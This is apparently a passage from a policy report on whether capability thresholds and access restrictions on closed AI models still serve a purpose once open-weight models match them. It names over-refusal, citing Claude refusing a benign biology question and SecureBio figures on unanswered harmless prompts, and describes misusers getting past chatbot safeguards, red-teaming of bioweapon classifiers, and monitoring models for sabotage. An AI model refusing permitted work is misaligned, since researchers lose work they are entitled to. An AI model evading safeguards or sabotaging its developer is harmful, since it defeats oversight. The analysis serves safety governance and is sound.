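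Criminals also sell services to people who don't want to choose or run a model themselves. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes one that can write malware and is sold by subscription. But ThreatDown (2026), a report on cybercrime, found that most products marketed as criminal AI either are scams or pass requests to a mainstream model. Google likewise found that a service advertised as having its own model relied on commercial ones. If closed developers shut these resellers out, the resellers could presumably move to open-weight models, but they would have to rebuild their products first.

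People who switch to an open model may also get worse results, even if its scores are similar. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model's hacking ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. It made credible progress on open-ended research tasks but solved none of them. Software can also cause failures, as when Kimi K3 failed completely in Anthropic's programming tool on a task it could do elsewhere.

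Police operations against other criminal tools suggest how much this kind of friction matters. Lawfare describes the November 2025 takedown of Rhadamanthys, a program that criminals used to steal information from computers. Its customers could switch to newer alternatives, but adapting their attacks took time and effort. Rhadamanthys had gained customers the same way, when police took down its rivals. A restriction would probably have a similar effect on skilled attackers, slowing them down without stopping them.

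### Which models people use to cause harm

Most of the documented cases of misuse involve closed models, even though open-weight models may be cheap and unlikely to refuse. The security company CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups that were active between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), the groups mainly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. One group targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organisations. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models, based on logs collected by Cisco Talos, a security research group.

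The most detailed case outside hacking is Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members, who described using AI to plan attacks, maintain weapons and improve explosives. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the group's tools, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes these tools as mostly closed. Even Meta AI and DeepSeek, whose developers published weights, were available as ordinary chatbots that needed no downloading.

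This evidence supports restrictions less strongly than it appears to, partly because it comes mostly from users of closed models. Cisco Talos collected logs from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mostly use closed models, and Anthropic can report only on people who use Claude. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home may never appear in any report.

The people in these cases also had little reason to switch, because the closed models helped them. All four groups that CrowdStrike studied got past the safeguards. ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that a Boko Haram commander called the restrictions manageable, and that members tried another model when one refused. Most of that use dates from 2024, and the companies say their safeguards have improved since. If so, groups like this now have a stronger reason to switch, and they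 have the resources to do it. Islamic State had supplied one Boko Haram faction with training, encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and the factions had AI teams of five to 20 people.

Cases in which a closed model refused are better evidence about premise 5. Cisco Talos describes two. A hacker looking for weaknesses in cryptocurrency apps spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then moved to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. Another person, who was building a tool to knock websites offline and understood little programming, kept arguing with the same model instead of replacing it, but the model had already built the basic tool before it began refusing.

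Refusals also seem to be changing criminals' habits more widely. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company's study of criminal forums, found frequent complaints about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and one forum member called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". SecurityBrief UK reports that criminals increasingly prefer open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral. They accept weaker models because these are more predictable and nobody can cut off access in the middle of a task.

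So premise 5 looks right about organised groups and skilled hackers, who can find a substitute and put up with its faults, but it is less convincing about beginners. Cisco Talos found that how much people got out of AI depended largely on their skill, and that novices ended up with tools they could barely repair or improve. A less reliable model would make that worse. Nobody has measured what share of beginners would give up, and it can't be determined from two cases and some forum posts.

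### What developers learn from misusers

A closed service can help investigators even when an open equivalent exists, because some misusers will still try the closed model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company notices suspicious activity through its own tools or a tip, then works out what the user was doing and, where it can, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its safeguards. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that whoever runs a downloaded model is responsible for logging and monitoring, which doesn't help investigators if that person is the attacker.

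The records can be valuable. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking over one year, and shared some of the results with Verizon for its widely read annual report on data breaches. The analysis gave reason to doubt that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good guide to how dangerous they are.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported further misuse that it had stopped since December 2025, and said it had shared information with the authorities where appropriate. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five biology cases in which users got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says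 it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company describes its published cases as the most notable it has found, so they don't show how common such requests are.

Only one of these cases involved Fable or the Mythos models. Fable's stricter safeguards may have kept misusers away. But Fable 5 came out only in June, and the Commerce Department's order then took it offline for 18 days, so misusers had less time to try it than they had with older models.

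Most of these benefits come from monitoring a service, and requiring users to be vetted could reduce them. If Anthropic turned away everyone it had not vetted, it would no longer see what they wanted to do. A few might expose themselves by applying with a false identity, but others would go to an open-weight model and leave Anthropic nothing to investigate. A developer that wants leads should therefore prefer to let people use a monitored model that refuses specific dangerous requests.

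### Researchers who switch

Honest users can also switch to open-weight models, and they have no reason to hide it. In bede.im's September 2026 comparison, a molecular biologist set a question about saponin, a soap-like substance that breaks open human cells in a patient's sample so that scientists can remove the human DNA and study the remaining microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The four open-weight models took three to 27 minutes to write reports that the biologist graded at 60% or higher.

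Factual accuracy was high in every report. The weaker ones lost marks mainly because they repeated doubtful claims from published studies or missed part of the explanation. The ranking means little because it rests on one question and one grader, and Opus 5.5 might have beaten them all if it had answered. But the biologist got usable work for a few cents from models that anyone can download. The paper advises researchers whose field triggers Claude's safeguards to find a backup model.

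Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), a French news article, reports that some security researchers have also left heavily restricted American models for open-weight ones, including Chinese models. The article describes this as bad for security overall. Hugging Face similarly switched to GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach.

Developers can make switching less necessary by refusing more precisely. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while refusing about 99% of the dangerous ones throughout. The model improved with almost no loss of protection, but it still left more than four in ten acceptable prompts unanswered.

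### Where a gate stops being worthwhile

An invented example shows how many misusers could switch to an open model before a restriction on a closed one stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the restriction turns away 100 would-be misusers a year. With access to the closed model, 20 of them would have bypassed its ordinary safeguards and carried out successful attacks, each costing society $5 million. Without any capable model, none would succeed. The restriction also costs honest researchers $20 million a year in lost work.

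The gate has to prevent four of the 20 attacks to cover that cost, so it stops being worthwhile when 16 of the 100 people switch to an open-weight model and succeed with it. The table shows how many attacks the gate prevents, depending on how many people switch and how likely they are to succeed.

| Share who switch | 10% of switchers succeed | 16% succeed | 20% succeed, as with the closed model |
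|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 15 | 14 |
| 60% | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| 90% | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 0 |

If the open-weight model is just as good for attackers, the gate stops being worthwhile once more than 80% of them switch to it. If only 16% of switchers succeed, the gate breaks even when everyone switches, and if only 10% succeed, it is worthwhile however many switch. With these numbers, the objection holds only if nearly all attackers switch and succeed nearly as often as before.

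The example treats all misusers alike, which favours the gate. Suppose instead that 95 of the 100 are amateurs and five are experts, and that an amateur's attack causes $1 million in harm and an expert's causes $100 million. Without the gate, 15 amateurs and all five experts succeed. With it, all five experts still succeed by switching to the open model, but only three amateurs do. The gate prevents 12 of the 20 attacks but only $12 million of the $515 million in harm, and that $12 million is less than the gate costs researchers.

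In biology, however, the main fear has been that models will let amateurs do what only experts could do before. If an amateur's attack also costs $100 million, preventing 12 of them saves $1.2 billion, so small obstacles that make beginners give up are very valuable. Premise 5 concerns only how many people a gate stops. Even if it is true, stopping those few people may justify a gate if each could do enormous harm.

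The objector also has to allow for researchers who switch to open-weight models. Suppose that in the original example they can recover 80% of their lost work this way. The gate then costs them $4 million instead of $20 million, and preventing a single attack is enough to justify it. A good substitute therefore weakens premise 6, about the burden on researchers, while strengthening premise 5. If the open-weight model were a perfect and free substitute for everybody, the gate would neither protect nor burden anyone.

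Honest researchers will find it harder than misusers to switch to an open model. A hospital may forbid its scientists to send patient data to an unfamiliar hosting company, or take months to approve a new model, whereas a criminal can start using it the same day. Vetting favors honest researchers, because it gives them a way to regain access to the closed model that most misusers won't have. A restriction could therefore remain worthwhile long after an open equivalent appears if vetting is quick and fair, but it might not if researchers have to wait six months.

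When attackers can turn to an open model, a narrow restriction is easier to justify than a broad one. Marshall and colleagues estimate that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could help someone cause a catastrophe. Refusing to help with that fraction hinders researchers little, so a developer can justify it even if most attackers use an open model instead. A restriction on general research ability withholds help with every science, so it would have to stop many more people, or much worse attacks, to be justified.

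## What a capability threshold is for once open models have passed it

The marginal-risk objection ends with the claim that a capability threshold no longer serves a purpose once anyone can download a model that has crossed it. Two cases from 2025 test this claim. Anthropic and OpenAI each applied special safeguards to a closed model because of a threshold, and open-weight models have since outscored both models.

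### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Classifiers block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, trusted users can get exemptions, and extra security makes the weights harder to steal. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required these safeguards before the company could release a model past the relevant threshold. In August, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, a rating that under its own rules also requires strong safeguards before release. It had already treated ChatGPT Agent as High, according to Wallace and colleagues. The public could use both Opus 4 and GPT-5, so the thresholds restricted access to one dangerous capability rather than to the whole model.

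Open-weight models later overtook both on Epoch AI's general index:

| Model | Type | Released | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Closed | April 16, 2025 | 147.3 | 144.2 to 154.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 22, 2025 | 143.4 | 140.4 to 150.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Open-weight | July 25, 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
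| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | April 20, 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B passed Opus 4 64 days after Opus 4's release, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after 256 days. The models' score ranges overlap so much that the true dates could be quite different. A new version of DeepSeek's R1, released six days after Opus 4, scored only about a point lower than Opus 4. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored less than two points below GPT-5.

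A bigger problem is that the index measures general ability, not the ability to help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than both Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, yet OpenAI judged it to be below High in biology. The gpt-oss tests by Wallace and colleagues give more direct evidence. On laboratory troubleshooting, Qwen 3 Thinking, almost certainly the same model that had just passed Opus 4, did clearly worse than the worst-case gpt-oss, which did worse than o3. So an open-weight model could pass Opus 4 on the general index but do worse on a biology test than a closed model that had not reached OpenAI's threshold. However, the researchers did not fine-tune Qwen for biology, as an attacker might.

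It is also uncertain whether the closed models had crossed the thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 for the same reason. The largest laboratory trial with beginners, which used leading models from summer 2025, found no clear benefit, though it could easily have missed one. The danger that the thresholds describe may therefore not have existed yet in July 2025, in which case it could not have spread then.

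### What the companies did next

Both companies kept their safeguards on later models. Marshall and colleagues noted in July 2026 that Anthropic was applying safeguards equivalent to ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4.8 and that OpenAI still classified GPT-5.5 as High in biology. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company also paid outsiders to look for ways around its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It compared their results with those of an automated system it had built for the same job, and in October declared that the system had met its goal of matching or beating the outsiders. With Fable 5, Anthropic had already extended its blocks to most of biology.

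The companies may have kept safeguards and formal risk assessments without rejecting the objection. Their newer models were better than the open-weight ones. GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, more than six points above Kimi K2.6. Safeguards on GPT-5.5 protected that lead, so someone who accepted the whole objection about GPT-5 could still have wanted them. The companies also had legal reasons to keep formal risk assessments. Marshall and colleagues point to obligations under the EU's AI Act, which took effect for general-purpose models in August 2025. The companies' statements about their rivals are better evidence of their views on the objection.

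### How developers take account of their rivals

A developer first decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then which safeguards to apply. Rivals' models mostly don't affect the first decision. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whether a model is High in biology depends on how much more it helps novices than the "tools available in 2021" did. A model does not drop below High when someone publishes an open-weight model that helps just as much. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same 2021 baseline. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic similarly asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise need, for example in a world where the best AI models were those of 2023.

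OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline to choose which dangers to track. One of its criteria, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired, is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it with existing tools such as those of 2021. A harm can therefore still count as net new after an open-weight model released in 2026 makes it possible.

Rivals can affect the second decision. OpenAI acknowledges that another developer might release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and that this could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". (Critical, the level above High, covers models that could create a new kind of threat.) If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it may adjust its own safeguards, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards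 "more protective than the other AI developer".

Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. Its wording is stricter than the marginal-risk objection in one way, because the rival's model must already exist. A forecast that an open-weight equivalent will arrive within months is not enough. But the last condition offers little protection when the rival is an open-weight developer. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so almost any working safeguard on a closed model is more protective. The decision then depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

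OpenAI may change the clause. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

Anthropic has moved further from fixed commitments. It originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains that the old policy aimed to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now thinks that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections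 would set the pace". It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

The new policy lets Anthropic cite marginal risk to justify going ahead when the absolute risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry. Anthropic must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

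OpenAI's conditions mainly limit the outcome, while Anthropic's mainly regulate how the company reaches its decision. OpenAI could not knowingly lower its safeguards in a way that meaningfully raised overall risk. Anthropic could accept a high absolute risk, but its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the combined risk from all developers' models. This acknowledgment is useful because a company that reported only marginal risk could truthfully say that a dangerous model added almost none.

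Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. This promise does not depend on what rivals do, so it would still apply if an open-weight model had the same ability. However, the company can change the policy, and has done so four times since February. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current in December.

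Tse and colleagues, writing for an open-weight developer, give a different reason to move a threshold. They argue that the level at which a model becomes unacceptable depends partly on societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. If DNA suppliers screen orders better, a model that was too dangerous to publish last year might be acceptable this year. This approach ties a higher threshold to improved safety, unlike raising the threshold whenever a rival publishes something, which may happen when people are less safe.

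### How small increases add up

Judging every release against the latest models can hide a large rise in risk. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises total risk by less than 10% over what is already available. Ten models come out in turn, each 5% riskier than the best one before it, and all ten pass. But every release raises the baseline for the next. If total risk starts at R₀, then after n releases it is

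Rₙ = R₀ × 1.05ⁿ

After ten releases, risk has risen by 63%. If the models caused 100 expected deaths a year at the start, they now cause 163, though each release added fewer than eight. A test against the original baseline would have stopped the second release, which raises total risk to 10.25% above that baseline.

The releases could come from different companies, with closed and open-weight developers taking turns and each comparing its model with the other's latest. OpenAI's clause does not prevent this, because it requires each adjustment to avoid a meaningful increase in risk but does not limit the total increase from several adjustments. Tse and colleagues advise watching for increases that add up, which would help if developers compare current risk with the risk at a fixed point in the past.

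A good reply to this argument is that a fixed limit might not have stopped the rise either if only one developer kept it. Suppose one company makes the odd-numbered releases in a series of ten, and its rivals make the rest. The company promises never to release a model that takes total risk more than 10% above the starting point, so it stops after its first release. If its rivals still reach the same risk levels on the same dates, risk rises by 63%. If each rival release instead adds only 5% to the existing risk, the six releases raise it by 34% in total. If everyone keeps the limit, risk rises by 5% and stays there.

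How much the company's restraint achieves therefore depends on how far its rivals build on its work, which is the point disputed in premise 3. The reply justifies the company's decision to release, but not measuring risk solely against the latest models, because then nobody would notice the 63%. A company that concludes it cannot stop the rise can still record it, and a government that wants to stop the rise will need that record.

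### Which functions survive

Developers and governments use thresholds for several purposes, and an open-weight release affects them differently.

The most obvious purpose of a capability threshold is to trigger restrictions on access to a model. Once an equivalent model is free to download, the harm that restrictions still prevent may justify narrow limits on weapons-related biology, but that is a weaker reason than the developer had for setting the threshold.

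Higher capability thresholds still matter after an open-weight model passes a lower one. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic training make known biological weapons, but not that it could help experts create new ones. If an open-weight model matched Opus 4.8 at the lower level, the case for safeguards at the higher level would not change.

Some of the measures a threshold triggers are also unrelated to outside users. When a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it widely in its own systems. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical work on AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or its own models. The availability of a downloadable model elsewhere does not make a company's own model less able to sabotage the company's work. This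 matters a good deal for research ability because AI companies will probably give their best research models access to their own code and experiments.

A threshold can also serve as a warning to governments and defenders. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues reasoned that open-weight models could soon cross critical thresholds, because closed developers had reported that their own models were approaching them and open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind by the estimates they used. In the opening case, judging by general scores, this warning came 64 days ahead for one model and 256 days for the other. Defenders who expected eight months each time would have had only about two for the first model.

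A capability threshold can still serve as a warning after open-weight models pass it, though it then marks a present danger instead of a future one. This works only if the threshold stays at a fixed level. Suppose a government instead defines a dangerous model as one that gives much more help than the best open-weight model. Once an open-weight model catches up, the closed model no longer counts as dangerous and the open one never does, so the warning would end just when the most people could misuse the capability.

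Companies already tie work on public defences to their capability thresholds. If a model can substitute for scarce weapons experts, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. OpenAI says it will contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness if a model reaches its Critical level in biology. This work remains useful after an open-weight model passes the threshold, and some of it becomes more urgent. Tse and colleagues likewise write that if a developer discovers after publication that its open-weight model is unacceptably dangerous, the remedies have to come from the wider ecosystem.

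Developers can warn earlier if they don't wait for proof that a model has crossed the line. Google DeepMind has an alert threshold below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Marshall and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and that Google applied extra safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did something similar in cybersecurity. On August 18, 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first at that level. Some early warnings will be false, as the one for Opus 4 may have been, and people may take the next one less seriously.

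A developer can also use a threshold to bind itself, by writing down in advance what it will do at a given level so that it cannot decide under commercial pressure that the danger is acceptable. Astra shows how this can work before a capability spreads. OpenAI commits in its framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. As the threshold came closer, the company tightened security and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, which Constantin reports added about 20% to computing costs. A company without such a rule might have taken the same steps, but it could have skipped them more easily.

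Diffusion weakens this function most. A developer is under the greatest pressure to relax its promise when rivals have passed the threshold without safeguards, which is also when clauses about rivals allow it to do so. A promise with such an exception therefore stops binding the developer in some of the circumstances it was meant for. But a promise without one may not last either, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because it expected the promise to become burdensome and useless. It admitted in its explanation that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen".

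The remaining commitment is largely a duty to explain. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and obtain extra approval if it relies on marginal risk. These requirements still constrain the company somewhat, since directors may refuse to sign a report that admits to a high absolute risk. A company can also hold back without a binding rule. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Outsiders can welcome such a decision, but without a binding rule they can't plan on another.

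Finally, a threshold can be a rule that other developers may adopt. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, but the spread of thresholds supports it. GovAI notes that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

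This kind of rule still works after the first open-weight model passes the threshold, provided that enough developers want to join it. They cannot recall that model, but they can agree on what to do at the next threshold. A fixed threshold is easier to agree on because it is the same for everybody. One that each developer sets relative to its rivals differs between companies and changes with every release, so nobody can tell whether a rival has broken it.

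Some of Anthropic's commitments on what it calls highly capable models, which can automate AI research on a large scale, depend on its competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. This second commitment would no longer apply if one company published the weights of a highly capable model without being able to show that the model was safe. An open-weight release could therefore weaken closed developers' safety commitments as well as the restrictions they place on their own models.

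### Four designs

Diffusion damages some functions of a threshold more than others, so a threshold can be revised instead of being kept unchanged or dropped. The table shows how long four threshold designs would have kept special safeguards on the two models in the opening case. Designs that need a comparison use Epoch AI's scores, and the three-point margin in the second design is arbitrary.

| Design | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
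|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | No end date | No end date |
| Level set three points above the best open-weight model | Until May 28, 2025 at the latest | Until January 2026 |
| Gate that expires when an open equivalent appears | Until July 2025 | Until April 2026 |
| Fixed warning with a relative gate | Warning from May 2025; gate until biology tests show an open equivalent | Warning from August 2025; gate until biology tests show an open equivalent |

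If open-weight models have caught up, a fixed threshold keeps safeguards in place too long and burdens researchers for little protection. For Opus 4, a fixed threshold would probably still have been the right choice in July 2025, because the biology tests suggest that Qwen3-235B was not yet dangerous by OpenAI's standard. A fixed threshold also does not require anyone to judge correctly when two models are equal, which is a considerable advantage when the scores are this imprecise.

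The relative level works badly because it measures who is ahead, and a developer can be far ahead with a harmless model. Within a week of Opus 4's release, DeepSeek's R1 update narrowed the gap to about one point, much less than the margin of error, and Anthropic could then have removed its safeguards. The same rule would have restricted GPT-4 in 2023, when it was far ahead of any open-weight model. Two years later, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity.

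An expiring gate avoids that mistake because it starts at a fixed level of danger, but it is hard to know when to end it. By Epoch AI's scores, the gate on Opus 4 would have ended on July 25, 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released 11 days later, would have needed no gate, because its score of 144.7 was still below Qwen3-235B's. Both decisions would have rested on a general index that provides little information about weapons. A sensible rule would require independent testers to show that the open-weight model helps with the dangerous task about as much as the closed one. The developer should not make that judgement alone, because it earns money from lifting the gate.

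Letting the gate on GPT-5 expire might have made little difference. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, and the new model would have had its own gate. Researchers and attackers who wanted help at GPT-5's level could download Kimi K2.6. Lifting the old gate would mainly have helped scientists whose employers do not allow open-weight models. Expiry helps more when open-weight models have matched a closed developer's newest model, as happened with Opus 4.

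The last design separates the announcement of a danger from the response to it. When a closed model reaches the fixed level, the developer tells governments and the public, and applies a gate. When testers find that an open-weight model has reached the same level, someone issues a second warning, and the developer may relax the gate if it no longer prevents much harm. In the opening case, the developers would have issued warnings about Opus 4 in May 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The gates would have stayed in place that summer because there was no biological evidence to justify relaxing them, and the release of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 would have been a good time for new tests.

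OpenAI and Anthropic already have much of this design. Both judge at least some models against a fixed year, and both let rivals' releases affect how they handle a dangerous model. But neither company's clause reliably produces the second warning. OpenAI must make an announcement only if it adjusts its safeguards, and Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors only if it relies on that comparison. A closed developer that kept its restrictions could stay silent about an open-weight model that had made them useless. Governments can fill this gap by testing open-weight models themselves, as the British and American institutes do for hacking ability.

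The design still allows small increases to add up. A developer could meet the conditions each time it relaxes its gate a little after an open-weight release, and still end up with no gate. To prevent this, it would need to limit the total change since a fixed date, and probably always keep a minimum set of safeguards. Monitoring and account bans are good candidates because they burden honest users much less than refusals do and still catch some attackers who never switch to open models.

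### A threshold for research ability

Anthropic already has a threshold that comes close to general research ability. A model crosses it if it can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, the company tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers.

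Anthropic defines the threshold by two signs. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Such a threshold can serve as a fixed warning because the developer can watch for both signs in its own laboratory. It works much less well for a relative or expiring gate, because someone who downloads an open-weight model cannot easily find out whether it could do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff. It is also hard to attribute a doubling of AI progress to one open-weight model that thousands of organisations are using in private.

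Existing tests do not yet show how many months open-weight models trail in research ability. Until they do, a developer that lifts a restriction on research ability because an open-weight model is equivalent will be relying on scores for general ability. In the summer of 2025, those scores placed Opus 4 below a model that OpenAI did not consider dangerous.
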